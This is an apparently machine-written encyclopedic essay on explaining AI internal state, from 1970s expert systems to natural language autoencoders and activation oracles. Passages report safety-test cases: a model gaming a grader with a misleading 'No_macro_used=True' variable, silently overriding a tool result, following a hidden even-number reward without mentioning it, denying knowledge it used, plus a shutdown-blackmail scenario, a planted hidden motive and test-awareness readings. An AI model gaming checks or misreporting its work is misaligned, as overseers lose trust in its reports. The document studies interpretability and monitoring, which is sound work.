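# Explaining an AI system's internal state to the person using it

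## From showing a system's workings to explaining them

Explaining an AI system to its user means describing what the system did, or is doing, in a way the user can follow and act on. The description concerns the system's internal state, which is everything the system holds and computes between input and output. In older programs, this state is mostly the rules the program has applied and the facts it has stored. In a neural network, it is largely activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce while processing an input. Research on the subject began with medical advice programs in the 1970s and is now called explainable AI, or XAI.

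Transparency means making a system's internal state or workings available for inspection. Explainability is a system's ability to give an account of its state or behaviour that a particular person can understand. A system can be fully transparent without explaining anything, as an early medical program shows, but many writers use the two words interchangeably.

In the 1970s, researchers at MIT wrote the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of digitalis. The drug steadies the heartbeat but is poisonous at doses not far above the useful one, so the program lowered the dose for patients with conditions that made them unusually sensitive to it. A physician could have the program print, in English, the steps it had just carried out. For a patient with myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency, the printout showed that the program had asked about myxedema and the user had answered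 "present". The program had then added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removed it from the "degradable conditions", set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction".

All of this was accurate, because the program generated the text directly from its code and the record of its run. Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, pointed out that most of these steps were record keeping. The code needed them so that the reason for the reduction would be recorded for later use, but they play no part in medical reasoning, and Swartout thought they were more likely to confuse a physician than to help. The printout contained no plain statement that the program was going to lower the dose, only the number 0.67, and no reason why a patient with a thyroid deficiency should get less digitalis.

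The printout was faithful, meaning that it correctly described what produced the behaviour. (A plausible explanation is one that sounds convincing to its reader, whether or not it is faithful.) It failed because it did not connect with the physician's mental model, the picture of a system that a person uses to predict what it will do. A physician presumably thinks of a dosing program in terms of sensitivity, dose and effect, not as a list of degradable conditions. The program also had no user model, an estimate of what its user knew, believed and wanted, so it gave the same text to a cardiologist and to a programmer hunting for a bug. The text suited the programmer better. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, likewise concluded that printed reasoning traces in general helped with debugging but did little for most users.

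### From reciting rules to answering people

The best-known program of this kind was MYCIN, a Stanford system of the 1970s that advised physicians on treating infections. It stored its knowledge as several hundred if-then rules and reasoned backwards. To identify an organism, it looked for rules with conclusions about identity, then for the facts those rules required, and prompted the physician when it needed one of those facts. It recorded the whole search as a tree of goals and rules.

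That tree made explanations easy to produce. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a session in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital and the physician types WHY. The program moves one step up the tree and prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, that three facts about the organism are already established, and that if the infection did not start in hospital, a rule gives strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale) for a certain family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves up another step, while typing HOW moves down to the rules or answers behind a fact. When the physician asks how MYCIN knows the result of the gram stain, a standard laboratory test, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question. Scott and colleagues stated openly that the design rested on the assumption that printing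 a rule is enough explanation if the rule adequately shows why the program acted.

William Clancey found out how much that assumption left out when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. His standard example in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, because the drug binds to growing bone and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule correctly in every case without containing this explanation, so no command could retrieve it. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that as a newcomer in 1975 he had understood all the words in the rule but could not see why it was correct.

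The order of MYCIN's questions was sometimes even less informative. A student might want to know why the program considered one hypothesis before another, and often the reason was that someone had entered one rule before the other.

Swartout reached the same conclusion at MIT that programmers use medical reasons to write the code, but the code does not contain those reasons. In the spring of 1979, he had medical students and fellows use the Digitalis Advisor and answered whatever questions they asked aloud. The trials were informal, and he did not formally analyze them. One user wanted to know why the program recommended a temporary reduction. Swartout could explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis, but the program's printouts did not explain this. Another user was unsure whether "stable" kidney function in one question could describe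 kidneys that worked badly but steadily.

His remedy was XPLAIN, a system that wrote the dosing program itself and kept a record of the derivation. It started from medical facts and general principles, such as that a patient should get less of a drug if they have a factor that worsens its harmful effects. It used these to break the goal of administering digitalis down into individual arithmetic operations. When asked why it was lowering a dose for high blood calcium, the system could look up the relevant step and find that calcium and digitalis can both cause the same dangerous heart rhythm. The drawback is that someone must first write down the medical knowledge in a form from which a machine can derive code.

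By the late 1980s researchers had begun to consider the person receiving the explanation. In *Tailoring Object Descriptions to a User's Level of Expertise*, Paris compared how devices were described in encyclopedias for adults and children, and in car manuals for mechanics and for novices. An adult encyclopedia described the telephone by listing its parts and their properties, while a children's encyclopedia explained that when somebody speaks, sound shakes a disc, which squeezes carbon grains together so that more current flows. Earlier systems had varied only the amount of detail, but Paris concluded that a reader's knowledge changes the kind of information a writer gives. Her program TAILOR could use either style or mix them. Her evidence showed how writers describe devices, but not whether their readers understood.

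Any such program depends on its user model, but Moore and Paris (1992) argued in *Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models* that nobody can guarantee that a user model is complete or correct. Their system therefore accepted "Huh?" as a reply. It recorded what each part of an explanation was for, as Moore and Swartout (1989) had proposed in *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*, so it could look for the part that had failed. Cawsey (1991) went further in *Generating Interactive Explanations* and let users interrupt an explanation partway through.

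Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, changed what had to be explained. People had written MYCIN's rules in medical vocabulary, but no one writes a deep learning model, and its parts have no names. Héder, of the Hungarian research institute SZTAKI, notes that it is odd to call such a model a black box, since anyone with access can examine every detail of it. People do not, however, understand those details. Much of XAI therefore went back to trying to expose the internals, and the older work on users received little attention for a while. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) borrowed the word "soliloquies" for the typical result, a long recital of a system's entire reasoning. At best, these recitals give people more than they want, and at worst they rely on a kind of reasoning people do not understand.

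### What people expect from an explanation

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) tried a different way to refocus explanation on the user. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another, and complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuitions instead. One of his four findings is that citing probabilities satisfies people less than citing causes. The other three describe the form explanations take, and the medical programs provide an example of each.

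*Explanations are contrastive.* People usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls the alternative the foil, and it often goes unspoken. In Swartout's trials, a user asked how the Digitalis Advisor calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body, and added that the figure was a little lower than expected. The old program could answer the literal question by reciting the calculation, but the user probably wanted to know why the figure wasn't higher. A contrastive question can also be easier to answer, because the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases and can give a complete answer without knowing every cause. *Explainable AI* (2017), a shorter paper on the same theme, credits this point to the philosopher Peter Lipton.

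*Explanations are selective.* People pick one or two causes out of a long chain and do not expect the rest. Clancey noticed this with the tetracycline rule. A full account would trace how the drug affects the chemistry of growing bone and so discolours teeth, and it could continue down to the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are content to hear that the drug discolours children's teeth, and nobody needs to be told why that is bad.

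*Explanations are social.* An explainer passes on knowledge in a conversation and adapts it to what they think the listener already believes. Clancey wrote a small program that explained why alcoholism makes meningitis from a particular bacterium more likely. Its explanation was that the patient is apt to breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and has weakened defences. This is accurate and enough for a physician, but a reader who does not know that the bacterium normally lives in the mouth and throat will miss the point.

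Miller's evidence comes from people explaining things to other people, so applying it to machines is an inference. He supports it with de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect the same sort of explanation from them. That seems reasonable, but it does not show that an explanation with these properties leaves anyone better informed. The properties have still shaped later designs, including model reconciliation, which corrects only those user beliefs about the system that make its behaviour look wrong. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) presents model reconciliation as having all three properties.

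### Competing definitions

The National Academies committee, writing about military teams of people and machines, treated display transparency and explainability as components of a broader "system transparency". *Display transparency* gives operators a real-time understanding of what the AI system is doing, as part of their understanding of the situation. *Explainability* provides, in retrospect, information on the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation. The committee expected operators under time pressure to decide mostly from the display, and to use explanations afterwards to improve their mental models for next time.

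Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2021), in *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable*, collected definitions of transparency, explainability, interpretability and understandability, and found that each term had been used at least once to mean how well people understand a system. In their own framework, which does not consider timing, transparency means disclosing information and explainability means clarifying the disclosed information. In their search-and-rescue example, a robot discloses information when it says the team should search the kitchen, and clarifies it when it adds that its sensors show two people trapped there.

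Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, define transparency more strictly, requiring an account that matches the system's actual logic and that the intended user readily understands. By their definition, the myxedema printout would not be transparent to a physician, whereas Verhagen and colleagues would call it transparent but in need of clarification. Anyone comparing studies of whether "transparency" helps users therefore has to check first which kind the experimenters built.

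### Whether explaining requires disclosure

Behind the vocabulary lies a real disagreement about how much an explanation owes to the system's actual workings.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, developers should use models simple enough for people to read, so that showing the model's workings is enough to explain its decisions. She objects to the common practice of training a second, simpler model to imitate a black box and presenting it as the explanation. The imitation cannot be perfect, since a perfect one could replace the original. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

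Worse, an imitation can match the outputs while relying on different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that their model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model can reproduce the scores by using race even if COMPAS doesn't. Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and she reports that three rules about age and past crimes predict re-arrest equally well.

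Rudin makes a strong case, but mainly for tables of data with meaningful columns. She grants that interpretability is much harder to define for images, and no one has a readable rule list that can do what a large language model does. Readability also doesn't guarantee that users will understand a system. Physicians had reason to be confused by the Digitalis Advisor even though its code was open to reading and its printout was faithful. A readable model solves the problem of finding out what happened, but someone still has to tell the user. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong also assumes that an explanation is a copy of the whole model. An answer to one contrastive question covers much less and can be entirely true.

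In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, the sociologist Esposito (2023) treats explanation as a form of communication. When people explain themselves, they offer a reformulation that fits the question, without revealing their neurons or even their thoughts. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or elaborate. She therefore considers it a double standard to demand that machines reveal the process behind their conclusions. Without that demand, in her view, there is no need to choose between powerful systems and explicable ones, because an opaque system can still give reasons. Esposito finds the same idea in European data protection law, which entitles people to contest automated decisions and, according to regulators' guidance, does not oblige companies to disclose the full algorithm.

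Her description of human practice is hard to dispute. Clancey found that physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were correct. But the same material also shows the trouble with explanations that don't have to match the internal state. Medical students used to learn that bacteria eat glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis. Research has since discredited that explanation. It is still a good memory aid, but a student who reasoned further from it would go wrong.

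That is the main objection to Esposito, and Rudin puts it more sharply. Suppose a court told a defendant that the model rated him a high risk because of his race, when the model had actually used his age and record. He could understand the statement and object to it, but he would be contesting something the model never did, while an error in his recorded convictions went unnoticed. Esposito wants explanations to give people a form of control, and it is hard to see how they can without some check that the stated reasons are the real ones. The problem is pressing for language models, because the reasoning text they write before an answer reads like an explanation whether or not it is faithful.

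So there is a case for requiring both a true reading of the internal state and a message fitted to the person. Verhagen and colleagues come close to this when they treat explainability as clarifying what transparency has disclosed, though their framework is mostly about sorting concepts. The best argument for requiring both is that an explanation can meet either requirement without meeting the other. The myxedema printout was already as accurate as it could be, but it was badly fitted to its reader. The race explanation of COMPAS is easy to grasp but quite possibly false, and better wording would not have made it true.

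The objection is that this may ask for too much. A true reading of a large neural network may be unavailable or available only in fragments, and every omission or simplification made for the user moves the message further from that reading. Both problems are real, but they are stronger reasons to give up on completeness than on truth. Miller's work suggests that people do not want a complete account anyway. A system can say one true thing about the difference the user asked about, and where it has no reliable reading, it can say so. Rudin's advice is still a useful practical rule, because when a model that people can read does the job equally well, getting a true reading from it takes almost no work.

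Explaining an AI system's internal state to a user takes five steps. A person or program has to read the state and verify the reading, estimate what that particular user already knows, choose which facts to give, put them in words the user can follow, and then check whether the user has understood.

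## Reading the internal state and checking the reading

MYCIN and the Digitalis Advisor recorded the rules and steps they had applied, so a builder could look up what they had done. Anyone who runs a language model can also record its internal state, but that record is an enormous quantity of unlabeled numbers.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the safety testing of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Testers gave the model a simple arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. An operator would want to know why, but could not tell from the log. The model may have worked out the answer before calling the tool and kept it, or it may have redone the calculation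 after getting an odd result.

A builder can look for the answer in the model's reasoning text, in its replies to questions about itself, or in its activations.

### Reasoning text

A model's step-by-step reasoning text is easy to obtain and read. It also has some effect on the answer, because a model generates each word from the words before it. But developers mostly train models to write text that leads to correct answers, and text can do that without describing how the model reached them.

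*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reviews the experiments that exposed this gap. Models often gave the same answer after researchers cut their reasoning text short or put errors into it. When researchers planted a misleading hint in a question, models followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Turpin and colleagues reported the hint effect in 2023, and Chen and colleagues found it again in reasoning models in 2025.

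*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests 16 frontier models, mainly by deleting one sentence of reasoning at a time and recording whether the answer changes. On judging the sentiment of a text and on grade-school maths, fewer than 18% of sentences were necessary for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning (training by reward) depended more on their sentences. However, writing out more reasoning did not always increase this dependence. On the sentiment task, Grok-4 depended on its sentences even less with its reasoning mode on than with it off.

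A low score on this test doesn't mean the reasoning is false. Frontier models probably don't need written steps to tell that a film review is negative, and a deleted sentence may repeat something stated elsewhere in the text. When a model can't solve a problem without writing things down, the answer presumably depends more on the text.

Even if a reasoning text is faithful, people may misread it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences influenced later ones. They had two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 grade-school maths problems, producing 30 reasoning texts. To find the real dependencies, they deleted only one earlier sentence and had the model generate a chosen later sentence again. They turned off random sampling so that only the deletion could cause a change. Another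 language model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or less as influence and 8 or more as no influence, and excluded the rest.

The researchers turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the problem, the reasoning up to a target sentence, and four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, it also showed how the target would have begun without the influential sentence. Eighty people answered all 50 questions. All spoke English as their first language and had at least a bachelor's degree, and they could earn a bonus for a high score.

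On average, participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Technical background, education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no measurable difference. Agreement among participants was also an unreliable guide. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on texts from DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9% on texts from Qwen-3, which is worse than guessing.

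Even a careful reader can get a question on this test wrong. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because deleting that filler sentence made the model start its next sentence with what it should find first. The obvious choice is an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting it changed nothing, presumably because the model could still read the figure in the problem itself.

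The experiment is good evidence that readers follow the logic of a text, and that this logic is a poor guide to which sentence made the model write which other sentence. It is weaker evidence about models. In the sprint example, the deletion changed the next sentence but did not necessarily change the final answer. Levy and colleagues measured the effects of single sentences, in two models, on problems that both models solved every time. They did not show that the texts contained false statements or that the answers were independent of the texts. A user can still check a calculation by going through the written steps, but can't reliably tell from reading alone what made the model write them.

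A builder can treat a statement in a model's reasoning text as a lead, but can't conclude much from the absence of one. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test, and its reasoning text showed this suspicion more often than readings of 50 sampled activations did. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". Its written output didn't mention misleading whoever graded the script, but readings of its activations described the variable as a trick on the grader.

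### Asking the model about itself

The simplest approach is to ask the model why it did something. Its answer is also generated text, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

A model may be unable to report what its activations contain. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to guess an author's age or native language, or the period of a book. They gave it either the document or English descriptions of its own activations from when it had read the document. The model did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings they tried of each question, so the activations held information that the model could not use when asked directly. This weakness may shrink as models improve, since the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was far more accurate from the documents alone.

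The wording of a question can also determine whether the model answers correctly. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts about invented people. The models answered open questions about those facts with over 80% accuracy, but were near chance on yes/no versions of the same questions. A model may also answer dishonestly. Some of the test models in the same study adapt their replies to the user's gender but deny knowing it.

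Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a follow-up question lets the model reread the whole conversation and draw new conclusions. Its reply may then describe what it can infer now rather than what was in its internal state when it acted.

People also have trouble explaining their own choices accurately. Šekrst and Geld cite an experiment in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and the experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants did not notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The experimenters could catch the mistake only because they had a separate record of the original choice. A language model's activations can serve as such a record if someone can read them.

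### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a compact code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In the natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the code is a passage of English. The system uses three copies of one language model:

1. The *target model* stays unchanged and reads some text. The researchers record one activation, h, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. It belongs to a single token, which is a word or a piece of one.
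2. The *verbalizer* receives h at the point where a word would normally enter the network, along with a fixed instruction to describe it. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The *reconstructor* is a copy that ends at the layer h came from. It reads only the verbalizer's text and produces an estimate of the original activation, written ĥ.

The training signal is the squared distance between h and ĥ. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, which gradually moves its estimates closer to the originals. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. In the open-model versions, it writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to a close reconstruction. Training doesn't grade the descriptions for truth, because there is no list of correct ones to compare them with.

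This objective doesn't require readable English. The verbalizer and the reconstructor could develop a code that people can't read, and in some early runs the text did turn to gibberish while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model reading them would be "thinking about". The verbalizer was trained to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. During the main training, a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another, kept the verbalizer's writing close to what it was after this initial training.

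The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the finished descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. A drawback of the warm start is that the verbalizer learns its vocabulary from another model's guesses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

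FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average of all the activations, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, which is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. The second average is the error of a system that always outputs h̄, whatever the description. That system has an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction has an FVE of 1.

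Suppose there are only two activations, (3, 1) and (1, 3), with two numbers each instead of thousands. Their average is (2, 2), and the squared distance from each to the average is 1 + 1 = 2. The reconstructor returns (2.4, 1.2) for the first and (1.8, 2.6) for the second. The squared errors are 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40 and 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, and their average is 0.60. The FVE is 1 − 0.60 ÷ 2 = 0.70.

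The real systems reached about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training. These figures come from comparing lists of numbers, so they don't measure what share of the sentences is true.

### What the descriptions get right and wrong

The researchers wanted to see whether a description was related to behaviour, so they gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had begun the second line, already mentioned a rabbit.

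The researchers edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into two activations. The researchers scaled the difference between them and added it to the model's real activation at the line break. When the scaling was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. When the researchers instead replaced the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme.

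In a second test, the user asked for an odd number, but the developer's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. The test complements the rhyme test because the edit did not name the output the researchers wanted. However, small changes to the prompt alter the model's behaviour, and the result does not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

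The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description of the couplet quoted a line about painting in a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The researchers had another model extract the checkable claims about the input and judge whether they were true. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about the theme of a text were true, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or thing and 24% of claims about details. Most of the false claims were close to the truth. For instance, a description of a passage on Korean royal records named a real chronicle that the passage did not mention. Further training improved reconstruction but left the rate of false claims roughly unchanged.

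Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which a judge model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. They also found that with longer training, descriptions became less informative about how a model had solved a maths problem, even as the reconstruction score kept rising.

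All of these error rates concern claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading it. No one has an error rate for claims about the model's own processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading descriptions for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens, and confirming anything important by another method. They also warn that the verbalizer is a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation does not contain. Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to read every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens.

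With those precautions, the descriptions have been useful. Researchers used them to find the faulty training data behind a model's tendency to answer English speakers in Russian. Anthropic's public summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), also reports a test with a model that Anthropic had deliberately given a hidden motive. An automated investigator found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

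In the case of the rigged tool, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had computed 491 early on and later drew on that stored answer. The researchers then built an attribution graph, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output. In the graph, a feature for "ends with 91" was active while the model was still reading the problem, and it outweighed the tool's result when the model answered. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

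### Asking questions of an activation

A natural language autoencoder gives whatever description its verbalizer produces. An operator with a specific question, such as whether the model had already worked out the answer, might prefer an activation oracle, which is a language model that takes activations and a question about them as input.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the instructions the target model had received, and some were yes/no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. The researchers then tested the oracles on problems unlike any of these. In one test, the target models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best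 earlier method for reading activations.

In any such result, the reader model may simply be recovering the text that the target was processing and answering from that. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues tested for it with the invented people. They showed the target model only a person's name and asked the oracle for a fact that was not in the text, such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% for open models, and reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles were evidently reading something beyond the input, but not accurately enough for anyone to rely on a single answer.

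Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, so an oracle often answers even when it has little to go on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by 10% in either direction. A question also supplies material for a convincing wrong answer. An oracle is therefore more useful for following up a lead than for finding one. If an autoencoder's description mentions a stored result without prompting, that is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked whether there was one.

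### Identifying a state and saying what it does

Šekrst and Geld make a more basic objection to natural language autoencoders. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the activation, and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second part describes its role. If the second part instead claimed that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed vector. The training never compares the claim with the activation's actual role, which is what a user wants to know about when they ask why.

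They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Internal features suggested that the model first arrived at Texas and then at Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the reading had been wrong, the replacement should not have produced that answer.

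In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) measured a related weakness by using the reconstructor as a judge. The reconstructor ranked the true description of an activation above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the true version higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance. The false claims were all about the content of the conversation, which ought to be the easiest kind to catch.

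Defenders of the method can point to the rhyme and reward tests, where changing the words of a description changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld accept those results but argue that the new words select a different region of the space of possible activations, from which the reconstructor supplies a vector. The reward test shows that some state affects the model's choice, but that state could be a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. All of these would respond to the edit in the same way.

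*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the descriptions. The researchers added and subtracted activations, as in the well-known example where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", and had the verbalizer describe the results. At the most informative position, it named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. Descriptions therefore follow a vector's content closely, even for combinations the verbalizer never saw in training, though this result still concerns only what an activation contains.

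The evidence that activation-reading tools can identify causes is weaker. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a predictor judges whether a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Using these tools, including autoencoders, did not improve predictions over reading the transcript alone. When an edit did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's text explicitly stated that a concept caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the claims. It usually mentioned both and left the reader to guess the connection. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) adds that closely matching the activations from an altered prompt may not reproduce the behaviour that prompt causes.

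Šekrst and Geld seem to be right that a reconstruction score cannot certify an explanation. This matters less than it may seem, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never relied on the score alone, and because the reconstructor makes interventions much easier, a use Šekrst and Geld themselves suggest. A builder can edit the part of a description about what the state does and run the reconstructor again. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score does not support that part. If it changes, the builder can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the description implies.

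Descriptions are hardest to check when no one can observe the right answer. Anthropic reports that descriptions indicated the model was aware of being tested in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that this measure falls when they make test prompts more realistic, and rises or falls as expected when they push the model's activations towards or away from awareness. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only tracked artificial-looking prompts could behave in the same way. So far, the evidence supports the claim that the model's activations distinguish tests from ordinary use, but not the claim that the model believes it is being tested.

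### Choosing a source and checking it

The evidence suggests the following order of work before a system tells a user anything about its internal state.

1. **Write the explanation as a claim that could be false**, and decide in advance what would count against it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, begins a five-stage method this way and shows why it is needed. In the small model GPT-2, 15 internal features responded strongly to particular names and looked important for a task about names. With all 15 disabled, the model still got 98% of the test prompts right.
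2. **Use ordinary records wherever they exist.** Logs show which tools ran, what they returned and which documents the model received.
3. **If the claim is about something in the input, change the input and run the model again.** To find out whether a user's age affected some advice, remove the age and compare several runs. This needs no access to activations, and it answers a contrastive question directly. If the same information appears in more than one place, remove every instance.
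4. **If the claim is about something the model computed but did not write, read the activations.** Take descriptions at several neighbouring tokens, keep the themes that recur and discard anything the transcript contradicts. Follow up with an oracle if one is available, and put each question in more than one wording. Reasoning text and the model's answers about itself can suggest claims to look for.
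5. **Test what remains by intervention**, with a prediction written down beforehand and a control such as a random vector. Test each claim separately, because one description can mix true and false ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges faithfulness claim by claim for this reason.
6. **Pass on only what the tests support.** Šekrst and Geld would let the required amount of checking rise with the cost of a mistake, and would mark untested claims about what a state does as hypotheses. If no claim survives, the system should tell the user that it has no reliable account of the reason.

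In the rigged-tool case, the log shows that the tool returned 492 and the model reported 491. The descriptions and the attribution graph both support the claim that the model used an answer it had computed before calling the tool. A builder without access to activations could test this by giving the model a sum too long to compute in advance. If the claim is right, the model should then report the tool's number. The only evidence that the model meant to deceive anyone is a few phrases at a single token, so users should not be given that as an explanation.

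## Estimating what the user knows

In the rigged-tool case, the system would tell the operator that the model used an answer it had computed before calling the tool. An engineer who works with language models can understand this immediately. An accountant who assumes that the tool does all the arithmetic first needs to hear that a language model can work out a short sum by itself. To decide whether to add that sentence, the system needs to estimate what the operator knows.

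### Help for novices can hinder experts

Research on learning suggests that giving everyone the extra sentence can hinder people who already know what it says. In what educational psychologists call the *expertise reversal effect*, help that improves a novice's learning does nothing for a more knowledgeable learner, or makes their learning worse. The usual explanation is that working memory can hold only a few things at once. A novice needs the extra text to connect one idea to the next. Someone who already knows the connection still has to read the text and match it against what they know, which leaves less capacity for whatever is new.

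*Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* reviews several studies in which readers who knew little about a subject understood it more deeply from an elaborated text, while knowledgeable readers did better with a less elaborated one. Leung, Low and Sweller found that adding a long explanation to an equation did not help advanced students, who could understand the equation on its own.

Experts and novices differ in more than knowledge, so comparing them can mislead. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* avoids this problem by assigning expertise at random. Ninety-three students read an introduction to statistical data analysis and then used a computer program on the subject. Some students, chosen at random, became the "experts" by reading a version of the introduction with added examples and illustrations, while the rest read a plain version. The program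 gave explanations to some students and not others, also at random. The reversal, in which explanations help novices but hinder experts, appeared on a test of applying the material to new problems but not on a test of remembering it. Applying the material is closer to what users of an AI system do when they predict how it will behave in a new case.

In 2025, Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod pooled 176 results from 60 experiments with almost 6,000 participants. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* reports that novices learned more with a high level of support, by about half a standard deviation, while learners with high prior knowledge learned more with less support. The eLearning Coach's *novice versus expert design strategies* adds that helping novices made more difference than withholding help from experts, and that the effect varied with subject and level of education.

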